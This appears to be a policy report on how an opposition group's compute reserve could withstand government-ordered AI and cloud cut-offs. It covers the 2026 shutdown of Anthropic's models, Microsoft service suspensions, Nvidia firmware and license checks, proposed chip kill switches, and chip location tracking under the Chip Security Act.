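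Hosting Fable 5 in a European data center did not protect access to it. AWS had offered the model from Stockholm as well as Virginia, but Anthropic asked AWS to revoke access for all users in all regions, according to Reuters' *AWS- Anthropic Has Asked Us To Revoke Access To Claude Fable 5*. Those cut off included ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency. Brussels had to negotiate with the White House to get access back, as The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) reported.

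The government relaxed the order in two steps. On June 26 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted a list of trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff, but only for Mythos 5. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) put the number of partners at more than 100, all US institutions. Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on June 30. Anthropic restored Fable 5, the far more widely used model, the next day, nearly three weeks after the shutdown. A customer with employees in Canada had sued on June 23, but the order ended through negotiation.

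Anthropic agreed in return to look for and address security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls. Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but interrupts harmless programming work more often. Users of a hosted model can therefore lose it entirely, or get it back in an altered form after a negotiation they had no part in.

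An entrencher would notice that few people had to agree to the letter. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the letter and did not need to. The State, Defense and Energy departments review export license applications, but they don't have to approve a letter that creates a license requirement.

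The letter also influenced OpenAI, which had not received one. On June 26, at the government's request, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 model only to a small group of partners. Anthropic had commercial reasons to resolve its dispute with the government. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Bove (2026) notes in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the risk of another shutdown could have hindered the sale.

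### Why owned hardware is a different case

The June order applied to an Anthropic service, so enforcing it did not require disabling any chips. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that when people use a model over the internet, its weights stay on the developer's servers. Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, kept running throughout. A group running a downloaded model on its own servers would have had no interruption that Friday evening.

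The same group would still have lost access to Fable 5 if it had been using it. Owning 10,000 GPUs lets a group keep running models whose weights it already has, but gives it no access to a model whose developer never releases the weights. The effect on an opposition group depends on how much worse its downloaded models are than the hosted ones it might lose. The difference may hardly matter for translating or sorting documents, but it may matter a lot for finding security holes. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a British and American government evaluation in which Kimi K3 failed to achieve the most serious kind of exploit on any of 41 tasks, while the best closed models averaged about 20.

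Using a hosted model also leaves records with the provider. Anthropic requires that all traffic on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 be kept for 30 days to check for misuse, and AWS warns customers that this data leaves AWS's security boundary. An entrencher with authority over the developer could demand those records.

The breadth of the shutdown was partly a weakness. Anthropic described a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and a government that switches off such a product harms its own companies and angers its allies. The resulting pressure may have helped end the June order quickly. An entrencher trying to stop one exiled party would not need to disrupt so many people, because a company can find a named customer far more easily than it can sort its users by nationality.

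### When the target is a single customer

Microsoft's suspension of services to Nayara Energy in July 2025 is a close precedent for that kind of cut-off. Nayara is an Indian oil refiner, and the Russian state oil company Rosneft owns 49.13 percent of it. The European Union sanctioned Nayara on July 18, and within days Microsoft suspended the company's Outlook email, Teams messaging and other office software.

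*When Governments Pull the Plug* (Christakis, 2025) found no public evidence that the EU had told Microsoft to cut off Nayara. EU sanctions forbid giving a listed company "economic resources", and official guidance says that services can count. Microsoft has European subsidiaries and staff, so continuing to serve Nayara could have put them in breach of EU law. The cautious choice was to stop everything first and work out the legal limits later. An American company therefore cut off an Indian customer because of European law, which means that the supplier state for a compute reserve need not be the provider's home country.

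Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court, arguing that neither American nor Indian law required the suspension. The Indian government said it did not recognize unilateral sanctions. Shortly before a scheduled hearing, Microsoft restored all the services and said it was discussing continuity with the EU. It is unclear how much the lawsuit contributed to that decision, because the talks were happening at the same time and the EU has not published any license or assurance. Still, Microsoft had a large business in India to protect, and a reserve's chances in a similar dispute would depend heavily on whether the host state took its side.

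The case of Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, is less clear. The United States imposed sanctions on Khan in February 2025. That May the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had blocked his email account and that the sanctions were hampering the court's work. Microsoft replied that "at no point" had it ceased or suspended services to the court. Both statements may be true, since one person could lose an account while the court kept its contract. Microsoft also said that it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the official's disconnection, which leaves it unclear who closed the account. Later in 2025 the court announced that it would replace Microsoft's office software with an open-source German package.

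An organization can collapse when several suppliers leave at once. Amsterdam Trade Bank was a Dutch subsidiary of Russia's Alfa Bank, and the EU had not sanctioned it. After the United States and Britain sanctioned its parent in 2022, Deutsche Bank, ING and UBS blocked its accounts, and many of its digital suppliers said they could no longer serve it. It went bankrupt that April while still solvent. Because the bank lost both banking services and software, it is hard to say how much damage losing the software did by itself, but a sanctioned reserve could easily lose both too.

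Christakis stresses that such suspensions have been rare and narrow, and that some ended quickly. Adobe announced in October 2019 that it would shut off its software in Venezuela to comply with a US order, then obtained a license within weeks and restored it. That required a government willing to grant the license, and an entrencher who wanted the service to stop would refuse.

### Promises, local operators, escrow and disconnected clouds

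Cloud companies have responded to European fears of a cut-off by offering several kinds of protection. These differ mainly in how much help a customer would still need from the provider after a cut-off.

| Remedy | Example | What still needs the foreign vendor | How long it has run without the vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract promising resistance | Microsoft's April 2025 promise to European governments | The entire service | Not at all |
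| Locally owned operator | S3NS, owned by the French company Thales, using Google's technology | New versions, security fixes, expert help | No public demonstration |
| Code held in escrow | Microsoft's backup copy of its code in Switzerland | Engineers who know the code, tools to build and test it | No public demonstration |
| Cloud built to run disconnected | Amazon's cloud for US intelligence agencies | Updates, replacement parts, usually staff | More than ten years without an internet link, but with the vendor's full support |
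| Self-run center with open-source software | The private cloud at CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva | Chip drivers and firmware | Since 2013 without a cloud vendor |

Microsoft promised in April 2025 to use every legal means available, including going to court, to contest any government order to stop its cloud services in Europe. A lawsuit might delay such an order, but Anthropic complied with the June order the same evening even though it disputed it. Microsoft made its promise to European governments and the European Commission, so an exiled party with an ordinary account could not rely on it.

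A local operator protects customers better because the people with administrator passwords work for a company that the supplier state doesn't govern. If the US government ordered Google to stop serving a customer of S3NS, Google could not simply log in and close the account. It could stop sending new software, which would leave the operator running the last version it had received. The Chinese company 21Vianet has run a separate version of Microsoft's cloud in China since 2014, the longest-running example of local operation. Microsoft has supplied the software throughout, so the example shows that local staff can operate such a cloud, but not how long they could maintain one without new software from Microsoft.

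Software escrow means leaving a copy of the source code with a third party, who releases it if the supplier fails to deliver. Microsoft keeps its copy in Switzerland and has promised European partners the legal right to use it if it ever has to suspend services. If releasing the code still required Microsoft to act, an entrencher could forbid it. Even with the code, the partners would need people who understood millions of unfamiliar lines, along with the systems that turn them into working programs. They would also have to consider whether US export rules still applied to the code. An escrow would be much more convincing if the partners had already rebuilt the service from it and run it for a few months without Microsoft's help.

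AWS opened a separate European Sovereign Cloud in January 2026, with its own infrastructure and staff who live in the EU. Help Net Security's *AWS European Sovereign Cloud* (2026), a sponsored article by an AWS executive, advertises its "operational independence." AWS designed it to keep running if its connection to the rest of the world failed. An order from Washington would be harder to withstand than a lost connection, because Amazon still owns the European company and could instruct its managers. German courts might protect managers who refused, but this has not been tested.

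Customers can go further by running a cloud company's software on their own hardware. *Microsoft adds EU access oversight and offline AI to its sovereign cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Microsoft is making its local AI software available on customers' machines and letting European partners oversee its engineers' access to its cloud. *Microsoft expands sovereign cloud offerings as data control concerns grow* (Singal, 2026) says that Microsoft is also giving customers more control over encryption keys. Oversight and key control mostly protect secrecy. A customer who holds the only key can stop Microsoft from reading the customer's files, but can't make Microsoft keep the service running.

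Buyers also need to check whether "local" cloud software still depends on its vendor. The standard version of Azure Local, Microsoft's cloud software for customers' own buildings, has to contact Microsoft at least once every 30 days. If it doesn't, existing virtual machines keep running but the customer can't create new ones. Microsoft sells a separate mode for sites with no connection. Amazon has run a cloud cut off from the internet for US intelligence agencies since 2014, which is strong evidence that the technology can work in isolation. But Amazon employees with security clearances maintain that cloud, and a reserve would lose that help in a cut-off.

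Christakis argues against isolation as a general policy. Countries that each built a separate cloud would duplicate the same fixed costs, receive security fixes more slowly, and still need updates, certificates and hardware from abroad. Certificates are digital files that machines use to prove their identity to one another. Those for public websites now last at most 200 days, so a disconnected site has to issue its own or its connections will fail as the existing certificates expire.

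Replacing cloud services would burden a compute reserve less than a national economy. A bank might use dozens of a cloud company's services, from databases to payroll tools, and would have to replace them all. A reserve that runs a few models needs logins, storage, a scheduler to assign jobs and a way to serve answers, and mature open-source programs exist for each. CERN has run a large private cloud on the open-source system OpenStack since 2013, and many of the world's supercomputers assign jobs with Slurm, an open-source scheduler. The analysts with five servers could manage with even less, perhaps one competent administrator and a spare copy of every program they use, but they could not write their own signed firmware for the GPUs.

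## Firmware, drivers and the question of remote shutdown

A GPU accepts only firmware signed by its maker, so the maker keeps some control over the chip long after selling it. The extent of that control depends on what the chip needs to start and how often it needs updates.

### From power-on to a running model

Nvidia digitally signs each version of its firmware with a private key and builds the matching public key into the chip. A circuit on the chip can check a signature with the public key but cannot produce one. Red Hat (2026), a software company, explains that the GPU makes this check before the operating system can communicate with it, to make sure that "the device owner" has not tampered with the firmware.

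The chip also records the oldest firmware version it will accept. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) quotes Nvidia's product brief for one H100 model, which lists this "rollback protection" as a feature. Once the owner has raised the minimum version, the chip won't start with an earlier one.

Next, the operating system loads the driver. In a server with eight GPUs, another Nvidia program sets up the links between them. The owners' AI software then loads CUDA, Nvidia's libraries for running calculations on its chips, and reads the model's weights from a disk. All these files can be stored on the server, and the chip already holds the key for checking the signature, so none of the steps requires a connection to Nvidia.

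The chips don't need daily contact with Nvidia, so an entrencher that controlled the company could not disable them by cutting off access, as it could with a cloud account. It would have to trigger a shutdown function already in the chip, get the owners to install a hostile update, let a required license run out, or withhold updates and wait.

### The dispute over kill switches

China's internet regulator has said it suspects that Nvidia's chips already contain a way to shut them down remotely. On July 31, 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company over the H20, a weaker chip designed for the Chinese market. The regulator said that American AI experts had revealed "mature" tracking and remote shutdown technologies in Nvidia's chips (TRT World, 2025). It demanded an explanation and supporting documents (Fortune, 2025).

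Nvidia denied the charge that evening, telling a Chinese newspaper that the chips give nobody "any means for remote access or control," according to Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025). Within a week its chief security officer, David Reber Jr., published a longer denial, as MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) reported. "NVIDIA GPUs do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors," Reber wrote in Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. Nvidia repeated the denial in December 2025, when it announced an optional fleet-monitoring service that reads data from GPUs but can't change their settings.

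Chinese officials kept urging companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). This is weak evidence that they had found anything wrong with the chip, because the advice also suited Beijing's policy of promoting Chinese chips. The regulator's statement did not name the American experts or describe how a shutdown would work. Nvidia's denial is unusually categorical, and the company would lose customers everywhere if it were proven to have lied. But Nvidia might not know what is in every component it buys, and an intelligence agency that had tampered with the chips would have no reason to tell the company.

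ASML can reportedly disable some of its lithography machines remotely, but a GPU in a disconnected building is harder to reach. Petrie (2025) proposes a lock for future chips in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, but observes that there is no reliable way to send an "off" signal to chips that are shielded, offline and in unknown places. A hidden function could instead act on a preset date, but it would stop every chip of that type, including those in the entrencher's own country, unless its designers had known which chips would go to the reserve.

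Proving that a chip has no remote shutdown switch is much harder than proving that it has one, which would take only a single shutdown in front of witnesses. Inspectors could review the design files and the firmware's source code, take apart a sample of finished chips and photograph the circuits, as Petrie suggests for detecting unauthorized changes. They would have to look closely, because Petrie estimates that a circuit that can check a license needs about 40,000 transistors, one two-millionth of the 80 billion in an H100. Inspectors could also run chips offline for months and record everything that connected ones transmit, but this would catch only functions that became active during the test.

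Hardware security academics told interviewers for *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that chip companies rarely ask leading research laboratories to stress-test their products. But Raspberry Pi, a British maker of small computers, challenged outsiders to break the security of its RP2350 chip and published the results, which *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) cites.

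On present evidence, the owners of a reserve can treat a hidden switch as possible but unlikely.

### A hostile update

An entrencher wouldn't need a secret switch if it could order Nvidia to write one. Nvidia could sign firmware that stopped working after a certain date or on chips with certain serial numbers, and the chips would accept the signature as valid. Nvidia has used software to limit its products before, when it slowed cryptocurrency mining on some of its gaming cards in 2021. Petrie guessed in 2024 that firmware requiring a license to run would be simpler than the mining limit, and would take about three months to prototype and six months for a sturdier version.

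The owners would still have to install the new firmware. GPUs in a self-run data center don't fetch firmware by themselves, so an administrator has to download and install it or set up a program to do so. Petrie faced the same problem when considering how to restrict chips that customers already had, and suggested that governments could compel owners to install new firmware, or make installation a condition of the warranty or of easier treatment when they next bought chips. An exiled party could ignore the order, and after a cut-off it would have no warranty or future purchases to lose.

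The danger is greatest before the owners realize that the supplier has turned hostile. If they or a contractor install every update automatically, they could install a harmful version like any other, and rollback protection might keep them from returning to the previous one. Testing each version on one server before installing it on the other 1,249 would reveal an immediate fault but not a delayed one. Once the owners distrust the supplier, they can stop updating, but they would then miss real security fixes.

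### Nvidia software that checks a license

Nvidia already sells some software that slows down or stops without a valid license. Most of it is for dividing a GPU among several users or for professional graphics, and a reserve can run AI models without it.

| How the owner uses the GPU | How Nvidia enforces the license | What happens without one |
|---|---|---|
| AI programs running directly on the server | No license needed for ordinary CUDA work | Full speed |
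| A whole GPU assigned to one virtual machine | No license needed for ordinary CUDA work | Full speed |
| vGPU for Compute, which shares GPUs among virtual machines | Software check | Full speed for a grace period, then almost none |
| Virtual workstations for 3D graphics | Software check | Performance falls in steps, starting after 20 minutes |
| Nvidia AI Enterprise, a package of AI software and support | Mostly by contract and by controlling downloads | No new downloads or support |

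Rafay, a company that sells software for managing GPUs, confirms the two entries on ordinary CUDA work. For shared GPUs, according to Nvidia's technical documentation page *Licensing*, a virtual machine that finds no license when it starts has 20 minutes at full capability. One that had a license and then lost contact with the license server has seven days by default. After that, computing performance drops "to an idle level" until the machine gets a license. On virtual desktops, an unlicensed GPU shows no more than three frames a second and can't use CUDA, according to Nvidia's *About GRID Licensing Reference*. Nvidia's *Virtual GPU Client Licensing User Guide* shows that the company enforces some of its simpler desktop licenses only through the contract.

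Nvidia writes elsewhere in its documentation that its AI Enterprise software "runs with or without a valid license server connection." This conflicts with the seven-day limit, unless it refers only to the products that have no software check. Owners who use vGPU for Compute would be safer planning for the seven-day limit.

If the example reserve used vGPU for Compute to share its GPUs among several opposition groups, and its machines got their licenses from Nvidia's own cloud server, Nvidia could slow them by refusing service. Machines already running would become very slow after a week, and any that restarted would become very slow after 20 minutes. The reserve could instead run the license server in its own building, where Nvidia lets customers change the grace period, and could then probably continue until its paid licenses expired. It could also avoid the license check entirely by giving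 each group whole GPUs. There is little reason to divide GPUs when running a large model, since one copy of Kimi K3 fills 40 of them.

### If Nvidia refused attestation

Attestation is a cryptographic check that a chip is genuine and runs approved firmware. The GPU measures its own firmware and settings and signs the result with a key unique to that chip. A verifier then compares the measurements with reference values from Nvidia and checks whether the chip's identity certificate is still valid. Nvidia runs three online services for this: one performs the whole check, one supplies the reference values and one reports whether certificates are still valid.

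An entrencher could make Nvidia withhold all three. In 2025 Nvidia announced that from August 15 users would need an account and an access key, and that it would sharply limit requests made without a key. Nvidia could close the reserve's account. The certificate service described in Nvidia's *API Documentation* also handles each chip separately, so Nvidia could presumably mark the reserve's 10,000 certificates as revoked.

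This would not affect ordinary AI work, because a GPU normally doesn't have to pass attestation to run. The check matters in confidential computing, a mode that hides data from the people who run the server. In that mode a GPU accepts work only after it has been marked "ready", and Nvidia leaves that step to the user or the control plane.

Refusing attestation would disable only what the owners have made conditional on it. Nvidia's *Attestation* describes a system in which a separate program releases passwords and decryption keys only to machines that pass, so without attestation the machines can't open encrypted software or models. If an American developer had let the reserve host a closed model in encrypted form, that model would fail the next time the reserve loaded it, but Kimi K3 could keep running on the servers beside it.

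Checking the chips locally only partly solves the problem. Nvidia's *Integration Options* recommends local verification for sites with no outside connection, but Nvidia's *Attestation using Local Verifier* shows that this method still uses the company's online reference values and certificate service. Nvidia's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes Trust Outpost, a product that keeps copies of both on site but requires an agreement with the company. A reserve whose owners control the building and trust its staff can do without confidential computing, but the owners would still benefit from running attestation once, on delivery, to find counterfeit or altered chips.

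### Chips that need permission to keep running

Several researchers have proposed building a license check into AI chips. They call this offline licensing, because the owner can load each license as a file without connecting the chip to a network. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a license as a temporary password for a fixed amount of work. When the chip has done that work, it shuts down or runs at reduced capacity until the owner obtains another license.

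Petrie's 2024 design would add the check to existing chips through firmware. Each license is for one chip and carries a regulator's signature. It grants an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace the chip's work. At start-up the chip checks its memory for an unused license. If the signature is valid, the chip marks the license as used and adds the allowance to a meter, which counts down as the chip works. When the meter reaches zero, the chip stops and checks for another license. Petrie's sample license allows 10^15 cycles, which an H100 running at about 1.7 billion cycles a second would use up in just under a week.

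Petrie's 2025 design would build the check into the circuits of new chips, using thousands of small "security blocks" that each control an essential operation, such as addition or data routing. Each block generates a random number, and the owner sends these numbers to the authority, which signs them and returns them as licenses. A block without a current license stops its part of the chip, which spoils the whole calculation. Ten thousand blocks would take up about 0.5 percent of an H100-sized chip.

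A third proposal would seal the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a separate "guarantee processor", which could enforce more detailed rules, such as a limit on the total computing used to train a model. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) leaves open who would set the rules, with options ranging from the chip's owner alone to a group of states voting together. The paper says early versions may have to compromise on security and on how complex the rules can be.

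None of these systems is a product. In 2024 Petrie thought that firmware licensing could reach existing chips within a year and that a hardware version could follow in two to four years. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recognizes that manufacturers would probably need a legal mandate or a treaty before they built such a system. Congress has moved partway toward a mandate with the Chip Security Act, a bill against chip smuggling. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, a policy group that opposes the bill, the 2025 Senate version would have had officials study ways to "modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips. The March 2026 text, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), requires a way to detect diverted chips, for which on-site audits could be enough, rather than a lock on every chip. In November, negotiators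 were considering the bill as part of the annual defense bill.

### Arguments for and against the lock

Supporters want governments to be able to act after chips have left the factory. A smuggler would have little use for a chip that stopped working within a week. If a laboratory found that a common training method produced dangerous systems, regulators could halt such training by withholding licenses, even on hardware sold years earlier. Petrie adds that chipmakers might gain customers, because governments could allow sales to places they now block.

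Nvidia replies that a built-in switch is a single point of failure that hackers could exploit. Nvidia and the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law cite the Clipper chip, a 1993 US government design that encrypted telephone calls but gave officials a way to listen. An AT&T researcher found a serious flaw in it the following year, and only one commercial phone ever used it. The center also warns that a shutdown could endanger lives where the chips run medical or safety equipment, and that foreign buyers might turn to Chinese suppliers.

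The Clipper chip is a good reason to doubt official assurances, but it differs from a license check. Its flaw let users keep the encryption while shutting the government out, which undermined official access without exposing anyone's calls. The privacy risk came from the back door itself, because the government was to hold copies of the keys. A license check needs no copies of users' keys and gives nobody a way to read their data. The worry about foreign buyers is more convincing, given how Beijing reacted to a switch that may not exist.

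A resistance movement has a different reason to object, which is that anyone who took over the licensing agency to entrench their power would also get its keys. Cryptography can show that a license came from whoever holds the key, but not that the holder is a lawful government. Petrie lists preventing anyone from using the blocks to stop legitimate work as a security goal, but treats how authorities decide on licenses as outside the scope of the design.

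### A reserve made of licensed chips

If licensed chips became standard, owning the hardware would no longer protect a reserve from a quick cut-off. If each license lasted a week and the owner had no spares, all 10,000 GPUs in the example reserve would stop within about a week of a refusal. Under Petrie's 2025 design, a power failure would stop them sooner, because each block's allowance returns to zero when the chip loses power. An entrencher would then have little need to withhold spare parts or security fixes.

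If the chips slowed down instead of shutting off, their owners could still use them. At 1 percent of normal speed, the full reserve could do as much work as 100 unrestricted GPUs, more than the analysts' five servers provide. But each answer would take a hundred times as long, so one that used to take ten seconds would take about 17 minutes. The analysts could still sort documents overnight, but the model would be too slow for conversation.

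Whether an entrencher could stop the reserve would depend largely on how many authorities had to approve each license. If three governments held keys and all three had to sign, an entrencher in any one of them could stop it, but if two signatures were enough, the other two governments could keep it running. Petrie mentions a two-thirds rule as a protection against stolen keys, and the same rule would protect a reserve if the key holders were independent. A host state would therefore have good reason to ask for such a rule, and a key of its own, before allowing these chips into the country.

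The owners might try to break the lock. One expert interviewed for *Verifying International Agreements on AI* said that the security community had broken every tamper-resistant key-storage device it had managed to get hold of. But breaking one device in a laboratory is weak evidence that the owners could unlock 10,000 GPUs, particularly if the designers had prepared for a well-funded opponent. Chips made before the lock was introduced would be safer, as long as nobody installed firmware that added one, so an opposition group might reasonably prefer them to faster new chips.

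### What happens when updates stop

For the GPUs that exist today, the entrencher's most dependable option is to have Nvidia stop supplying new software. The chips would keep working at first, because the installed firmware would still pass the signature check and the driver would still run. Every chip eventually stops getting new software. Nvidia introduced its V100 in 2017 and dropped it from new versions of CUDA in 2025, but owners can still run V100s with the older versions.

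It is also hard to withhold an update from one customer while giving it to everyone else. Nvidia posts its Linux drivers for anyone to download, which generally keeps them outside US export rules. To keep new drivers from a single reserve, Nvidia would have to restrict them for customers worldwide, and copies would probably still spread. Firmware for complete servers often comes through the server maker's support service, which can refuse a particular customer more easily.

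If the cut-off held, security would suffer first. When Nvidia fixed a flaw for its other customers, attackers could compare the old and new versions to find the flaw, which would still be present in the reserve. AI makes this faster and cheaper. An entrencher in Washington could attack the reserve with the best closed models, while the reserve's defenders might have only Kimi K3, which is far worse at exploiting flaws.

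Exposure depends on who can reach the machines, because attackers can usually exploit a driver flaw only if they can already run a program on the server. The analysts with five disconnected servers would face little risk from the internet, though a malicious document could still introduce hostile code. A public service with half a million users is far more exposed, and a reserve that lets several groups run their own programs is more exposed still.

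The owners could make some repairs themselves. In 2022 Nvidia published the source code for the part of its Linux driver that runs inside the operating system, so competent programmers can fix that part or adapt it to a newer version of Linux. An AI model could do much of the programming. But the CUDA libraries remain largely closed. Nobody outside Nvidia can sign corrected firmware either, so if the firmware had a flaw, the owners could only keep attackers away from it.

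New models would cause trouble more gradually. The programs that run them depend on particular versions of CUDA, which need a sufficiently recent driver. Volunteers often keep open-source programs working on older versions for a while, and the reserve's staff could adapt others. The chip itself would also cause some of the difficulty. The H100, for instance, has no circuits for the 4-bit floating-point arithmetic that Nvidia introduced with its next generation, so a model designed for that format would need conversion and would take up more memory.

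How soon the freeze would cause harm is a matter of judgment. A public service could be at risk within weeks if a serious flaw became known, while problems with new models would probably build up over two or three years. The analysts could keep using Kimi K3 with its 2026 software for as long as the servers lasted, but they might need months of programming to get a model released in 2030 to run at all.

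## Checking where chips are

Once a chipmaker sells a chip, it usually has no reliable way to know where the chip is. This worries the US government because smugglers have moved restricted chips into China on a large scale. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* cites an estimate of more than 450,000 smuggled chips in 2024 and 2025 alone. Researchers and members of Congress have therefore proposed location verification, which means any method of checking where a chip is after it has been sold. The aim is to catch smugglers, but the same system might also locate chips that belong to an opposition group.

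### Measuring distance by delay

The leading method relies on the time a signal takes to travel. A "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip an unpredictable random number as a challenge. The chip signs the number with its own secret key, as it does for attestation, and sends the result back. The signature identifies the chip, which could not have prepared its answer in advance because the number was unpredictable. The server measures how long the exchange took.

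Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 km per millisecond. Because the signal has to go out and come back, the server divides by two:

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Signals in fiber travel about 200 km per millisecond, so if a landmark in Oslo gets a reply after 8 milliseconds, the chip is at most 200 × 8 ÷ 2 = 800 km away. It could be in Norway, Stockholm or Copenhagen, but not in Beijing, which is about 7,000 km from Oslo, because a reply from there would take at least 70 milliseconds. A cautious official might instead use the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond, which nothing can exceed. That would raise the limit to 1,200 km and still rule out Beijing.

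Extra delay can make a chip seem farther away but never nearer. Cables take detours, network equipment queues data, and the chip needs time to sign. Each additional millisecond adds 100 km to the calculated maximum distance, so the chip that took 8 milliseconds might be across the street from the landmark. Only a fast reply is therefore good evidence of where a chip is. The system's operator can repeat the challenge and keep the fastest reply, or use several landmarks and find where their circles overlap.

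Even so, the results are precise only to roughly 10 to 1,000 km, depending on the method of calculation and other conditions, according to *Location Verification for AI Chips* from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group. Satellite positioning can be accurate to a few meters, but its signals often can't get through the walls of a data center and are too easy to fake, as AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains.

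Coarse results are often enough for export controls, which only require proof that a chip is not in a forbidden country. They work less well near a border. Vilnius, for example, is about 30 km from Belarus, which is under a US arms embargo. To prove that a chip in Vilnius was not in Belarus, a landmark beside the chip would have to receive its reply within 0.3 milliseconds, including the time the chip took to sign. It would be easier for an inspector to visit the site.

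The method also requires owners' cooperation. IAPS says it would let owners prove roughly where their chips are, but would not allow "invasive, unilateral monitoring." A chip can't answer a challenge if it is switched off, still in its box, or without an outside connection.

### What a tracking system would cost and catch

*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 assessment from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compared physical inspections, inspections of chips that owners mail in, video inspections, inventory software and several kinds of geolocation. It judged each method by whether outsiders can verify its results, how accurate it is, how well it resists tampering and whether officials can repeat it. Only physical inspections and geolocation by signal delay met all four criteria. The other methods were not secure enough, and some were also inaccurate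 or hard to verify.

CSET then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the costs of physical inspections and signal delay. Jacob Feldgoise, one of the researchers, told Tavenner that inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than signal delay did. The result is strong within the model, but it depends on the researchers' assumptions about smugglers, and nobody knows how many smuggled chips have escaped detection.

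CSET calls the overall cost "feasible but non-trivial." IAPS had earlier estimated that a software-only system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites another IAPS estimate, of 100 to 500 new landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each, which comes to between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. Using existing cloud servers, as a demonstration with H100s did, could reduce the cost. Even $12.5 million a year is small next to the $300 million or more that the example reserve would cost, so expense is unlikely to stop a government that wants such a system.

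CSET prefers a central system based on signal delay, with physical inspections to follow up suspicious results. The Bureau of Industry and Security would first let companies try different methods and could later require the best ones. One organization would keep track of where each chip should be, even if it changed hands several times. CSET recommends that an independent body certified by the bureau run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest.

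CSET also warns that location verification has significant shortcomings that have received too little attention. The system produces leads for investigators, some of which can be wrong. IAPS notes that a change in a data center's network connection can alter the delay even if nobody has moved the chip. According to IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, the method also reveals little while chips are being shipped or stored. CSET expects tracking to raise smugglers' costs, but Feldgoise says it is impossible to know how many smugglers it would deter.

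### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia already has an optional tracking and monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, which it announced in December 2025. The operator installs a small program on each server. According to Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide*, the program communicates with a service run by Nvidia, which gives the operator a nearly live view of every enrolled machine.

That view includes how busy the GPUs are, how much power they use, their temperature and their errors. Nvidia groups the machines by the physical or cloud location in which the operator enrolled them. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the service can also check the location independently, using data from the server and communication delays. PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs*, citing Reuters, describes the result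 as an indication of which country a chip is in.

The service would be less reliable for the example reserve than for newer hardware. Saturn Cloud's *NVIDIA Fleet Intelligence* lists the H100's generation of chips as supported, but without attestation, so the service would not cryptographically confirm which chips were reporting. This is a limit of the service rather than the chip, since the demonstration with H100s showed that they can sign challenges.

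On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neocloud" providers outside the United States, companies whose main business is renting out GPUs, to use the service. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, also reports that the service covers more than 100,000 GPUs and that Nvidia will continue to check customers' sites after delivery. An opposition group that runs its own GPUs for its own work is not a neocloud, but one that rents from a neocloud could have the machines it uses monitored without dealing with Nvidia.

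The announcement came while Nvidia was under investigation over smuggling. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on December 3 that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China. In June 2025, Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed, the Singapore company that US officials suspect of diverting chips. Huang said it did so because its staff had the impression during inspections that "they did not want us to look at some of the boxes," as Mollman (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*. Ending sales did not affect the chips Megaspeed already had.

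### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require location checks. Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and in June 2026 Huizenga offered a revised version as an amendment to the House's annual defense bill. Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) would give the Commerce Secretary a year to require that advanced data center chips sent to or transferred within a foreign country have a "chip security mechanism". The mechanism would have to show reliably whether anyone has illegally diverted the chip to a "destination of concern", meaning a country under a US arms embargo or any other country the Secretary chooses.

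The amendment lets the Secretary choose among several mechanisms, which would have very different consequences for a compute reserve.

| Mechanism in the June 2026 text | What the owner would have to accept | What an official could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Periodic on-site audits or inventories | Visits to the building | The exact address and which chips are there |
| Periodic confirmation that all chips are accounted for | Usually, an American company in continuous control of operation and repairs; the Secretary can also approve other organizations | Whether any chips are missing, and whatever else the company knows |
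| Signal delay, using a trusted landmark server | A network connection and suitable software or firmware | The chip's approximate location and whether it still answers |
| Another method or combination that the Secretary finds convincing | Depends on the method | Depends on the method |

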